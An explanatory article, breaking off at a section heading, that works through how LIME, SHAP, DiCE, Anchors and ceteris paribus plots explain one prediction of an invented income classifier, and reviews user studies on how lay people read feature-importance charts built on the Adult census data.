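# Explaining single predictions of tabular classifiers with LIME, DiCE, Anchors and ceteris paribus plots

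## An income classifier and four questions about one prediction

A tabular classifier is a model that assigns each row of a table to one of a fixed number of classes. Each row, or *instance*, describes one case, here always a person, and each column, or *feature*, records one kind of information about that person, such as age or weekly working hours. Organisations keep many of their records in this form, and classifiers trained on them can estimate, for instance, whether an applicant will repay a loan. A training algorithm builds the model from rows whose class is already known. The model may be a short formula, but it may also be several hundred decision trees, and nobody can follow how they work together by reading them.

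A person who receives a prediction from such a model, or an official who has to act on it, may well want an explanation. LIME, DiCE, Anchors and ceteris paribus plots are four common ways to produce one. They give quite different results for the same model and the same person because each answers a different question.

### The Adult data

Much of the research on such explanations uses one table of American incomes, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996), which has 48,842 rows and 14 features. Barry Becker and Ronny Kohavi donated it as a benchmark for learning algorithms on "socially relevant data", according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the data that fairness researchers use. Eight features are categories, including occupation, type of employer, marital status and education level (from "Preschool" to "Doctorate"). The other six are numbers, such as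 age, hours worked per week and capital gains. The label, which a model learns to predict, is whether the person's income exceeds $50,000 a year.

The table suits studies with *lay users*, people without training in machine learning, because nearly everybody has some idea of what its columns mean. Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020) chose Adult for *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* because they wanted a task in which common sense would suffice and participants would have to weigh several features against one another. Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*, switched to Adult after first giving 80 computer science students a table of medical measurements related to diabetes. Some of the students searched online for the meaning of the features or guessed, and they found it hard to remember numerical cut-offs that varied from one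 case to the next. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, included a five-feature version of Adult in their experiments on how lay users reason with explanations.

The Adult dataset is badly out of date as a picture of incomes. Its documentation gives the source only as a 1994 census database. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, rebuilt the table from the Census Bureau's records and traced the rows to an annual supplement of the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of about 60,000 households. Median income in 1994 was $26,000, and the $50,000 line fell at the 76th percentile overall, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. Almost all the Black and female instances are therefore below the line, which makes them easy to classify. A standard model reached 85% accuracy overall but 92.7% on women, whereas models often do worse on historically disadvantaged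 groups. Ghai and colleagues told their participants that the line was $80,000, to allow for inflation up to 2019. Ding and colleagues published replacement tables from newer surveys, and the one closest to the original has more than 1.6 million rows for 2018 alone.

Adult has another weakness as a stand-in for real decisions, which newer data would not fix. People already know their own income, and nothing happens to anyone when the model gets it wrong. Someone refused a loan, however, may want to contest or reverse the decision. Experiments on Adult can arguably establish whether people read an explanation correctly, but they are weaker evidence of what people would do with one when something is at stake.

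### Scores, thresholds and explanations from outside the model

Most classifiers compute a numerical *score* for each instance, often a probability, and predict a class according to which side of a fixed *threshold* the score falls on. Changing a feature can therefore move the score a long way without changing the predicted class, while a tiny change in the score can reverse the prediction if the score is near the threshold. Some explanation methods describe changes in the score and others describe changes in the class, so readers need to know which one a method describes to interpret its explanations correctly.

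Features can also *interact*, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of another. *Feature Interaction*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, explains that a sum of separate feature effects cannot then reproduce the prediction. For example, longer hours might raise a lawyer's predicted income but leave a shop assistant's unchanged. Hours then have no single effect, so a method that reports one number for them must average the cases in some way or choose between them.

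In another chapter, *Methods Overview*, Molnar separates models that are interpretable by design, such as a small decision tree, from *post-hoc* methods, which are applied to a model after training. The four methods here are all post-hoc. They are also *local*, because each explains a single prediction rather than the model's overall behaviour, and *model-agnostic*, because they only require feeding rows to the model and reading its outputs. The same method therefore works on a formula, a forest of trees or a neural network. Some versions of DiCE use more than the model's inputs and outputs, but its basic idea does not require this.

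According to Molnar, model-agnostic methods share a procedure. They alter some data, get the model's predictions for the altered rows and combine those predictions into a result. An altered copy of an instance is called a *perturbation*. Much of the difference between methods lies in which perturbations they try and how they combine the predictions, and the finished explanation shows neither choice.

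### Ana and the invented classifier

A model trained on Adult is too large for anyone to check an explanation of it by hand. A very small invented classifier makes the checking possible. It has four features and computes its score as follows:

score = 4 × gain + 2 × married + degree × (1 + *h*)

Here *gain*, *married* and *degree* are 1 if the person has an investment gain, is married or holds a degree, respectively, and 0 otherwise. The term *h* is 0, 1 or 2 for a working week of 20, 40 or 60 hours. The classifier predicts "above $50,000" if the score is 4 or more, and "at most $50,000" otherwise.

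| Feature | Values | Points | Share of the population | Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment gain | yes / no | 4 / 0 | 10% / 90% | no |
| Married | yes / no | 2 / 0 | 50% / 50% | yes |
| Degree | yes / no | 1 / 0 | 30% / 70% | no |
| Weekly hours | 20 / 40 / 60 | 0 / 1 / 2 with a degree, otherwise 0 | one third each | 40 |

The prediction to explain is for Ana, who is married, has no degree, works 40 hours a week and has no investment gain. Her score is 4 × 0 + 2 × 1 + 0 × (1 + 1) = 2, which is below 4, so the classifier predicts "at most $50,000".

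Multiplying by *degree* creates the interaction. An unmarried degree holder with no gain scores 1 at 20 hours, 2 at 40 hours and 3 at 60 hours, but the prediction stays "at most $50,000". For somebody without a degree, the same increase in hours adds nothing to the score.

The four features allow 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 rows, few enough to list. The classifier predicts an income above $50,000 for 14 of them. But 12 of those 14 include an investment gain, which is rare, and only 19% of the population is predicted above $50,000. A method that treats all 24 rows as equally likely will therefore describe the classifier differently from one that samples rows in proportion to how common they are.

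The features in the invented population are also independent, so knowing that somebody is married reveals nothing about their hours or degree. In real tables, features depend on each other. Adult, for example, has one column for marital status and another for a person's relationship to the household, with values such as "Husband" and "Wife". Changing only a husband's marital status to "Never-married" produces a row that no person could match. All 24 rows here describe possible people, so impossible perturbations cannot be the cause of a surprising explanation of Ana's prediction.

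### Four questions

People who ask why the model put Ana at or below $50,000 may want different things from the answer. An auditor might want to know **which features mattered most**. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) ranks the facts about Ana by their influence on her prediction and gives a signed number for each feature.

Ana may care more about **what would have to be different** for the model to predict "above $50,000". DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations) searches for altered versions of her row that receive that prediction, and returns several if it can.

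Another question is **what is enough to keep the outcome**. The Anchors method searches for a set of conditions, all true of Ana, under which the model almost always makes the same prediction whatever the values of the other features. Finally, someone interested in a particular feature can ask **what happens if only this feature changes**. A ceteris paribus plot (Latin for "other things being equal") shows the model's output for Ana at each possible value of one feature, such as her weekly hours, with her other features held fixed.

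Mindlin and colleagues used the same four methods to answer these four kinds of question when they let lay users question an income classifier in a dialogue. The answers differ in how many of the row's features they cover. According to Molnar, LIME expresses the prediction as a sum of feature effects, counterfactuals and anchors each use a subset of the features, and a ceteris paribus plot covers one feature at a time.

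### How studies measure understanding

Whether an explanation helps people has to be tested, and the result depends a good deal on the test. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed two tasks that much of the later work has adopted. In *forward simulation*, a person sees an instance and an explanation and has to predict the model's output. The correct answer is the model's prediction, even when that prediction is wrong. In *counterfactual simulation*, the person also sees the output and has to say what must change for the model to give a different one. For Ana, the forward task would be to predict which of the two income classes the classifier assigns to her row, and the counterfactual task would be to edit the row until the classifier switches.

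The second task has two versions. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, had participants move a slider to change one feature as little as possible, and counted it a success if the model's prediction flipped. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, made the change themselves and asked participants what the model would now predict, because this is easier to run at scale. It is arguably also easier for participants, who only have to recognise the effect of a given change instead of finding one that works. In *Rules or Weights?*, 340 participants were less accurate on the counterfactual task than on the forward one, which Bin Rawshan and colleagues attribute to the need to reason backwards from the outcome. The explanations shown to participants described the whole model instead of single predictions, and the data were about wine and mushrooms.

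The set-up of a forward test can inflate participants' scores. A LIME explanation normally includes the model's predicted probability, so participants who can look at the explanation during the test can see the answer. Hase and Bansal therefore tested people on instances that had not been explained to them, and compared each person's accuracy before and after seeing explanations. They also included equal numbers of correct and incorrect model predictions, so that knowing who really earns more than $50,000 would not help people predict the model's output.

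Even so, their participants matched the model on about 71% of the Adult items before seeing any explanation, compared with 50% expected from random guessing. They had already seen examples of the model's predictions, but familiarity with the subject probably helped too. A participant who links high income to the same traits as the model does will agree with it even when both are wrong. The familiarity that makes Adult convenient for lay users also makes it harder to tell what an explanation has added, so a study on this data without a baseline is difficult to interpret.

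*Comprehension questions* test understanding more directly. A study might ask whether longer hours ever raise the score of a person without a degree, or ask participants to describe the model's rule in their own words. The results can differ from those of simulation. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, asked 200 people to predict the decisions of a simulated AI that classified artificial curves, with a highlighted region as the explanation. Among those who received fully correct explanations, 23 predicted at least 80% of the test cases correctly. Only 12 of the 23 could name the pattern that determined the decisions; nine named a wrong one and two named none. Some of these 11 may have known more than they could put into words, but people can also learn to use an explanation successfully without understanding the rule behind it.

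The easiest measure to collect is *self-report*, in which participants rate how well they understood the model or how good the explanation was. Baer and colleagues found that these ratings were only loosely related to performance. They deliberately misplaced the highlighted region for some groups, and in the group with the worst explanations accuracy was 52.5%, about chance level. Yet 37% of that group agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of the group with correct explanations. The study used curves rather than table rows, and participants could not draw on prior knowledge, so the size of the gap may not carry over to Adult.

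People's ratings of an explanation can differ from how accurately they read it, because a misreading can feel just as clear as a correct reading. Answers to Baer and colleagues' five rating questions, which covered matters as different as understanding and level of detail, correlated strongly with one another (between 0.65 and 0.83) and weakly with accuracy (at most 0.24), as one would expect if people were mostly reporting a single overall impression. Hase and Bansal looked for a link between ratings and accuracy on Adult itself, with students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. A rating of 5 instead of 4 on their seven-point scale was associated with a change of between −2.6 and +5.3 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer, so the data are compatible with no link, but also with a modest one.

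## How LIME computes a ranking of features

LIME explains a prediction by fitting a much simpler model, called a *surrogate*, to the classifier's behaviour around one instance. The surrogate is usually linear, with one coefficient per feature. Sorting the coefficients by absolute size gives the ranking. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced the method in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), mainly with text and images in mind. The version for tables comes from their software library and differs from the paper in a few details. Some of these differences affect what a person like Ana reads.

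### From one row to a list of coefficients

The library first splits each numeric feature into bins at the quartiles of the training data, so an explanation can use a range, such as "age between 28 and 37", rather than just the column name. It leaves categorical features such as occupation unchanged.

LIME then generates perturbations, 5,000 by default. The source code, *lime tabular*, samples each column separately, choosing each bin or category about as often as it occurs in the training data. For a numeric feature, it then draws a number from inside the chosen bin, because the classifier takes numbers as input.

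The library keeps two versions of every perturbed copy. The classifier receives the version with actual feature values and returns its output. The surrogate receives a version in which each feature is 1 if the copy falls in the same bin or category as the instance, and 0 otherwise. For an instance with 40 working hours, copies with 20 and 60 hours both get a 0 if they fall outside its bin, so the surrogate cannot distinguish them on that feature.

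Copies that resemble the instance count for more in the fit. Their weight comes from a formula called a kernel:

weight = exp(−*d*² / (2 × width²))

With the ones-and-zeros coding, *d*² is the number of features on which the copy differs from the instance. (The 2 in the formula is not in the 2016 paper. It comes from a square root that the library takes.) The LIME library's documentation gives the default width as 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. A copy that differs from the instance on every feature therefore has a weight of about 0.41, however many columns the table has. So the default "neighbourhood" covers the whole table, with moderately more weight on copies closer to the instance.

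The last step is the fit itself. Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation of an instance *x* as the surrogate that solves

ξ(*x*) = argmin over *g* in *G* of L(*f*, *g*, π*ₓ*) + Ω(*g*)

where *f* is the classifier's output, *G* is the family of permitted surrogates, π*ₓ* stands for the kernel weights and Ω(*g*) is a penalty for complexity. L measures how badly *g* imitates *f* near *x*. For linear surrogates it is a weighted sum of squared errors:

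L = Σ π*ₓ*(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))²

*z* is a perturbed copy with its real values, and *z*′ is the same copy encoded as ones and zeros. The penalty in the paper forbids surrogates with more than *K* features. Finding the best *K* exactly is intractable, so Ribeiro and colleagues pick them with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero. They then fit the chosen features by ordinary least squares. The library reports up to ten features by default, which leaves out four of the features in Adult. It fits the selected features with ridge regression, which shrinks all coefficients a little. With 5,000 copies, the shrinkage makes almost no difference.

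### Ana's coefficients

LIME normally works on a classifier's predicted probability, but the same arithmetic applies to the score of the invented classifier. A positive coefficient then means that Ana's value of the feature pushes her score up, towards "above $50,000". Her three possible working weeks each get a bin of their own. Some of the copies look like this:

| Copy | No gain? | Married? | No degree? | 40 hours? | Score | Weight |
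|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana herself | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Ana with a gain | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.80 |
| Ana with a degree and 20 hours | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.64 |
| Ana with a degree and 60 hours | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0.64 |
| Unmarried, with a gain, a degree and 60 hours | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0.41 |

LIME draws the features independently, and the kernel multiplies a copy's weight by the same factor for each feature that does not match Ana's. With enough copies, each coefficient therefore equals the weighted average score of the copies that match Ana on that feature, minus the weighted average score of those that do not.

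Copies that match her on investment gain get no points for it, and the others get 4, so its coefficient is **−4**. The coefficient for marriage is 2 − 0 = **+2**. Copies without a degree get no points from the last part of the formula, while copies with a degree get 1, 2 or 3, depending on their hours. These points average 2 because the 20-hour and 60-hour copies have equal weight, so the coefficient for having no degree is **−2**.

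Hours get a weight of **0**. Among degree holders, copies that match Ana's 40 hours get 2 points, and the others get either 1 or 3, which again averages 2. The rise from 20 to 40 hours and the rise from 40 to 60 cancel because the coding puts 20 and 60 hours in the same group. In the two middle rows of the table, the surrogate receives identical inputs even though the scores are 3 and 5.

The coefficients and a constant of 6 add up to 6 − 4 + 2 − 2 + 0 = 2, which is exactly Ana's score. The surrogate accounts for about 95% of the weighted variation in the score across the copies. By either check it fits very well, even though it gives hours a coefficient of 0.

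Hours are irrelevant to Ana's score because she has no degree, but that is not why LIME gives her 40 hours a coefficient of 0. The coefficient would still be 0 if she had a degree and nothing else changed, although her score would then be 3 at 20 hours, 4 at 40 and 5 at 60, with the threshold in the middle. If she instead had no degree and worked 60 hours, her score would be 2 at any number of hours, yet LIME would give "60 hours" a coefficient of about +0.4, because some of the perturbed copies have degrees and long hours raise their scores.

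### The same person according to SHAP

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is the other widely used source of feature attributions. Lundberg and Lee presented it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), with a proof that only one way of dividing a prediction among its features has a certain set of desirable properties. The division goes back to Lloyd Shapley's rule for sharing the gains of a team among its members. In the notation of Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, the value for feature *i* out of *p* features is

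φ*ᵢ* = (1/*p*) × Σ*ₛ* [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)] / C(*p* − 1, |*S*|)

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other features, and C(*p* − 1, |*S*|) is the number of such sets that have the same size as *S*. The term *v*(*S*) is the average output when the features in *S* take the instance's values and the rest vary as they do in the population. The formula therefore gives the change in the expected score when one of Ana's features is revealed, averaged over all the orders in which her features could be revealed one at a time.

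Before any of Ana's features are known, her expected score is 2, made up of 0.4 for gain, 1 for marriage and 0.6 for degree and hours together. Learning that she is married raises the marriage part from 1 to 2, a contribution of +1.0. Learning that she has no gain removes 0.4. Learning that she has no degree removes 0.6, whether or not her hours are already known. Her 40 hours contribute nothing, because 40 is the average week and hours do not count without a degree. SHAP values always add up to the difference between the instance's output and the average output. Ana's score of 2 equals the average, so her values add up to zero.

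| Fact about Ana | LIME | Share of people who differ from her | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No investment gain | −4 | 10% | −0.4 |
| Married | +2 | 50% | +1.0 |
| No degree | −2 | 30% | −0.6 |
| 40 hours | 0 | 67% | 0 |

Investment gain ranks first in LIME's list but third in SHAP's, behind marriage and the degree. In this example, each SHAP value is the LIME coefficient multiplied by the share of people who differ from Ana on that feature, which accounts for the whole change in order. LIME compares people who have Ana's value with people who don't, so having no gain instead of a gain lowers the prediction by 4 points, however rare gains are. SHAP compares Ana with the average person, who almost certainly has no gain either, so having none barely lowers her prediction relative to the average.

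Both lists are correct answers to reasonable questions. A lack of investment gains is a good answer to "What is keeping her score down?" but a poor one to "What sets her apart from other people?" However, both lists appear as bar charts of signed numbers, usually under a heading like "feature importance", and readers can't tell from the chart which comparison produced it.

Amoukou and Brunel object to both LIME and SHAP for a different reason. They argue that an attribution should give no credit to a feature that, for the instance being explained, neither affects the output nor depends statistically on a feature that does. Their example is a model that uses one pair of features when a switch is negative and another pair when it is positive. When the switch is negative, the second pair has no effect, but SHAP still gives it credit because its averaging includes cases in which the switch is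 positive. They report the same failure for LIME. In the invented classifier, the degree is such a switch. For somebody like Ana who works 60 hours, the hours have no effect on the output, but SHAP credits them with +0.15 and LIME with +0.4.

SHAP's value of +0.15 seems to me arithmetically correct under its definition, since long hours raise the expected score of a person whose education is unknown. But it seems of little use to the person concerned, who knows whether she has a degree. Amoukou and Brunel's own proposal, R-LOCO, groups instances for which the same features matter and measures how much worse the predictions in each group become when a feature is left out.

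### What LIME recovers, and what it invents

For the general case, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) proved in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* that the coefficients approach fixed values as the number of perturbed copies grows, and they derived a formula for those values. The formula amounts to the calculation used for Ana above, the weighted average output of matching copies minus that of the others. Their analysis covers only numeric features and omits the feature selection step, but otherwise closely follows the library's default procedure.

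Some of the results are reassuring. A feature that the model never uses gets a coefficient of 0, apart from sampling noise. If the model is a sum of separate effects, each coefficient depends only on its own feature's effect. And if the model is linear, every coefficient is proportional to the model's own:

LIME coefficient = model coefficient × (mean of the instance's bin − average of the other bins' means)

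Ana's hours get a coefficient of 0 because of the binning. Her bin has a mean of 40, and the other two average (20 + 60)/2 = 40. Her coefficient would still be 0 without the interaction with the degree, for example if the classifier gave everybody one point for each extra 20 hours. Garreau and von Luxburg deliberately produced this effect with a linear model of ten features, each spread evenly between −10 and 10. The explanation looked sensible with four bins per feature, but with five, the instance fell into the middle bin for every feature and all ten coefficients dropped to nearly zero.

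The library's default of four bins has no exact middle, so total cancellation like Ana's should be less common, but the binning still distorts the coefficients. If the four bins are equally wide and evenly filled, a linear effect gives a value in an inner bin a coefficient only a third as large, in absolute size, as it gives a value in an outer bin. People with ordinary values will therefore tend to see smaller numbers than people with extreme ones. This is partly reasonable, but few readers of a bar chart would guess it.

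LIME gives two people the same explanation, apart from noise, if they fall into the same bins on every feature, even if the classifier gives them different outputs. But two almost identical people can get quite different explanations if a bin boundary separates them.

Models built from decision trees raise a more serious problem. A tree divides the table into rectangular regions and gives each region one output. Suppose a tree predicts a high income only for people in their forties who work more than 50 hours. A 45-year-old who works 10 hours is far from that region, and small changes to his row don't change the prediction. LIME still gives his age a positive coefficient, because copies that share his age bin sometimes land in the region and copies outside the bin never do. Garreau and von Luxburg call such results artefacts and show them for a tree with two features, where instances far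 from the only region with a high output still receive a large coefficient on the feature they share with it. They expect the artefacts to be less visible in tables with many features, where such alignments are rarer. The kernel doesn't correct the problem, because a copy's weight depends on how many features differ and not on how much they differ. A copy with 55 hours is treated as equally far from a row with 10 hours and a row with 45, provided the bins differ. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest a distance that uses the actual values.

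How much all this costs in practice is difficult to measure, since nobody knows the true attributions for a real model. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, got around this by generating data from known formulas with 20 features, of which only five or six mattered. He trained neural networks on the data and compared each method's attributions with the true ones:

| Data | Rank correlation with the truth: LIME | SHAP | Credit given to irrelevant features: LIME | SHAP |
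|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.70 | 0.64 | 17% | 16% |
| Nonlinear, few features | 0.36 | 0.51 | 62% | 41% |
| Interactions | 0.23 | 0.47 | 63% | 50% |

LIME does reasonably well where theory predicts it should, and badly where features interact. I would be cautious about the gap between LIME and SHAP, because Katakam defines the true attribution as the slope of the formula multiplied by the feature's distance from its average. That is a comparison with the average, which is closer to what SHAP measures than to what LIME measures. SHAP also does poorly on the interaction data, where it gives half of its credit to irrelevant features.

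On Adult, Katakam averaged each method's attributions over many people, blanked out the top-ranked features, retrained the model and measured the loss of accuracy. The results for five methods, including LIME and SHAP, were within 1.7% of one another. But a local explanation is meant to explain one person's prediction, and averaging removes that individual detail, so these results are little help in judging whether Ana's list is right.

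### When two runs disagree

LIME's perturbations are random, so it can give different results for the same prediction. In Ana's case, the coefficients for marriage and for the missing degree are +2 and −2, which are equal in absolute size. With 5,000 copies, each estimate is off by perhaps a hundredth or two, a negligible error but enough to decide which of the two features comes second. They could well swap places if someone ran the explanation twice, because a ranking has to list one before the other even when they are tied. Such a swap doesn't mean that the whole method is unreliable.

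Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, measure how stable a method's ranking of features is. They run the method 50 times on the same instance, which gives each feature a spread of attributions. They then use the overlap between these spreads to work out how many features at the top of the ranking have a reliable order. They tested 50 instances from each of four datasets, on diabetes, heart disease, mobile phones and customer churn. With a random forest as the model, SHAP was at least as stable as LIME for every instance in the diabetes and churn data, 96% in the mobile data and 74% in the heart data. LIME was at least as stable as SHAP for no instances in the diabetes and churn data, 16% in the mobile data and 36% in the heart data.

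On two of the datasets, SHAP's values were identical in every run, to floating-point precision. This helps anyone who has to defend an explanation later, but it doesn't show that the values are right, because a program that gave the same list for every case would also score perfectly on this measure. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) found a related trade-off among surrogate models for LIME. Linear surrogates were highly stable from run to run but too simple, while more flexible ones imitated the model better but varied more.

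The stability of LIME's explanations also depends on the model being explained. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) scored this stability for several tree-based models. On a table of German credit applicants, the score was 0.79 for a random forest and 0.64 for LightGBM, which builds its trees one after another to correct earlier errors. A bank that changes its model to gain a little accuracy may therefore also change how stable its explanations are, probably without checking.

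The simplest remedy is to fix the random seed. This makes the output repeatable but only hides the variation, so the order of two tied features is still arbitrary. Drawing more copies reduces the noise, and Garreau and von Luxburg recommend drawing as many as is practical. Other proposals improve how the copies are chosen. The library offers Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the draws evenly over each feature's range. *Green LIME* (2025) replaces random draws with ones planned using the statistical theory of experimental design, partly because averaging many runs takes a lot of computation.

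However, more copies cannot correct a surrogate of the wrong form. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) compared LIME with two linear explainers that satisfy a constraint LIME's surrogate violates. LIME's error was 1.2 to 1.6 times theirs across the benchmarks, including Adult. With only 100 samples, both explainers did better than LIME with 100,000 on all four benchmarks in that comparison. Raising the number of copies until the ranking stops changing removes the noise, but the ranking may still be wrong.

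### How wide the neighbourhood should be

The kernel width determines which copies count as close, and there is no agreed way to set it. Given enough copies, Ana's coefficients are the same at any width, but that is peculiar to her case. Garreau and von Luxburg varied the width for a model trained on wine data and found a coefficient that changed sign, so a reader would conclude that the feature raised the predicted quality at one width and lowered it at another. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), their earlier analysis of a simplified LIME, showed that an unlucky choice of parameters can make an important feature disappear from the explanation of a linear model.

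They advise keeping the width large and are content with the default, which they give as the square root of 0.75 times the number of features, slightly wider than in the library's documentation. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) argues that the default is too large to count as local at all. I think both are right. A copy that differs from the instance on every feature still gets 41% of the full weight, though it is not a neighbour in any ordinary sense. But with the ones-and-zeros coding, a narrow kernel leaves almost nothing except copies that match the instance on every feature. The surrogate then has almost no differences to fit, and all its coefficients shrink to zero. Coding the features into bins therefore largely rules out the narrow neighbourhood that "local" seems to imply.

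Studies apply the name LIME to very different settings. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) ran LIME with a width of 0.1 and 200 samples, using another software library, Captum, and normally distributed perturbations. With the ones-and-zeros coding, a width of 0.1 would give a copy with a single mismatch a weight of about e⁻⁵⁰, which is effectively zero. A finding about LIME from one study may not hold for another with different settings, so it helps to check the width and the number of samples before comparing them.

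Some variants of LIME try to choose the width automatically. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME variants, includes OptiLIME among these and warns that improving one aspect often makes another worse. Another approach is to make the surrogate accurate enough that the width matters less. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* tested its own variant, HF-LIME, at five fixed widths from 0.1 to 4 and at the default, and reports errors 64.8% lower than LIME's on average. For a random forest on diabetes data with a width of 0.1, the error was 0.072 with LIME and 0.009 with HF-LIME. These figures measure how closely the surrogate imitates the model, but not whether people can still read it, which was the main attraction of a linear surrogate.

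### Features that go together

LIME draws each feature separately, so the perturbed copies lose any connection between features in the training data. On Adult, LIME will therefore query the model about impossible people, such as a husband who has never married. The model's training gives no reason to expect sensible predictions for these rows, but LIME includes them in the fit like any others.

The obvious remedy is to vary features only in combinations that occur in the data. For SHAP, this means changing *v*(*S*) so that the unknown features vary as they do among people who share the known ones, rather than as they do in the whole population. The drawback appears if Ana's table gains a fifth column, "has a spouse", which always agrees with "married" and which the classifier does not use. If SHAP varies the columns independently, "married" keeps its +1.0 and the new column gets 0. If SHAP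 respects the connection, learning either fact reveals the other, so each column gets +0.5. The new column then has a positive attribution even though the classifier ignores it, and the missing degree, at −0.6, moves to the top of the list.

Researchers describe the choice as one between being true to the model and being true to the data, and Amoukou and Brunel note that the debate continues. An auditor who wants to know what the classifier computes should probably prefer the independent version, even though it creates impossible rows, because it gives no credit to a column the classifier ignores. The shared credit may be more informative for someone interested in how income relates to people's circumstances. The stability measurements above do not help to decide between the two, because Conti and colleagues assume that features are independent in the neighbourhood of the instance.

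Someone can deliberately build a model so that its attributions hide a feature it relies on, which gives auditors another reason to be careful.

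## What people conclude from a feature ranking

An accurate ranking can still mislead the person who reads it. Participants in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) considered feature importance one of the easier kinds of explanation to understand, but readers must still work out what to do with the weights. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan and colleagues argue that earlier studies often found explanations unhelpful but offered only guesses about why, and they set out to observe how people reason with explanations.

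### Four ways of using the bars

They first asked 20 undergraduates from various subjects to think aloud while predicting a classifier's decisions about rows with five features. The students saw the model's decision after each attempt. Some had *signed* charts, in which the colour of a feature's bar shows which class it favours and the length shows how strongly. Others had *unsigned* charts, which set the bars to zero for features that opposed the model's prediction.

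Ana's signed LIME chart would have bars of −4 for having no gain, +2 for being married and −2 for having no degree. Her unsigned chart would have bars of 4 for having no gain and 2 for having no degree, and would not show which income class each favours. It would have no bar for being married, as if that had played no part in the prediction.

Everybody with a signed chart added the bars, at least roughly. Many students looked only at the longest ones unless the case was close, and one just checked which colour was more common. For Ana the sum is −4, which correctly points to "at most $50,000". But adding the bars can give the wrong answer when the chart omits the surrogate's constant. If Ana had a degree and nothing else changed, her bars would be −4, +2, +2 and 0. These sum to 0, but her score would be 4 and the classifier would predict "above $50,000". Dieber and Kirrane (2020), in *Why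 model why?*, found a similar puzzle in a LIME chart about rain in Australia. A single bar in favour of rain had a value of 0.31, although the model's predicted probability of rain was only 0.21.

Students reasoned in more varied ways with unsigned charts. Some still added the bars, but had to recall from earlier cases which way each feature pushed the prediction. Others tried to remember cases with similar values on the features with the longest bars.

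A few students looked for patterns in the bars and ignored the feature values. One decided that a wine was type 1 whenever "vinegar taint" had a longer bar than alcohol. This is wrong because a feature can have the same bar in opposite predictions. In the invented classifier, investment gain has a bar of 4 both for Ana, who has no gain, and for a person who has one and whom the model places above $50,000.

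The remaining students ignored the explanation and relied on a few features they thought mattered in every case. One had used the bars at first but stopped because they seemed to lead to wrong answers anyway.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues then tested 335 people online with the Adult data and two other tables, on wine quality and forest types. Each participant saw signed bars, unsigned bars or no explanation. After ten practice cases with feedback, they predicted 18 cases with the bars visible and 18 without them, and then repeated the whole procedure. Because asking for their reasoning every time would have taken too long, the researchers wrote each strategy as a small computer model and chose the one that best matched a participant's answers in each session.

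| Strategy with unsigned bars visible | Share of sessions, by dataset |
|---|---|
| Adding the bars | 37–39% |
| Ignoring the explanation | 22–35% |
| Matching on the features with the longest bars | 18–37% |
| Matching on patterns in the bars alone | 3–7% |

These shares are estimates from 18 answers at a time, and random guessing best matched 14% of participants. When signed bars were visible, adding was the only strategy the method identified.

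Among people with unsigned bars, those who added did best, followed by those who matched on the longest bars, those who matched on patterns, and those who ignored the explanation. On the Adult data, only the difference between the first and last of these groups was statistically significant. On the wine data, both matching groups did worse than this order suggests. Bin Rawshan and colleagues suspect that the linear explanations misrepresented the wine model.

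### What the signs add, and what people retain

Bin Rawshan and colleagues trace the weaker reasoning with unsigned charts to the missing evidence against the prediction. A reader who can see both sides can weigh them. A reader who sees only lengths has to supply the directions, and has no way of knowing that an opposing feature has disappeared. The accuracy figures mostly support this account:

| Explanation | Bars during the test | Adult | Wine | Forest |
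|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | visible | 86% | 84% | 95% |
| Unsigned | visible | 80% | 65% | 62% |
| Signed | hidden | 80% | 67% | 57% |
| Unsigned | hidden | 74% | 69% | 59% |
| None | – | 68% | 61% | 58% |

With the bars visible, readers did significantly better with signed charts than with unsigned ones on the wine and forest datasets, but not on Adult. Prior knowledge is a plausible reason, since most people can guess that more education favours a higher income, but few have a view on how sulphates affect a wine. If so, studies on Adult will understate how much readers lose when a chart has no signs.

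Participants could score high with visible signed bars just by seeing which colour dominated, so the high scores don't show that anyone understood the classifier. On the forest data, accuracy fell from 95% to 57% once the bars were gone, which is no better than the accuracy of the group that had never seen an explanation.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues report, as a general trend, that practice with either kind of chart significantly improved later predictions made without the chart. Their detailed comparisons support this only for unsigned bars on the wine data. On Adult, participants scored 80% after signed bars and 68% with no explanation, a difference large enough to matter but not statistically significant. Only about one participant in seven, roughly 16 people per dataset, had no explanation, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit.

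The study also excluded 165 people who failed questions about how to read the interface. Its results therefore describe people who could read the chart, but a bank's customers would include many who can't.

### Chart designs and close decisions

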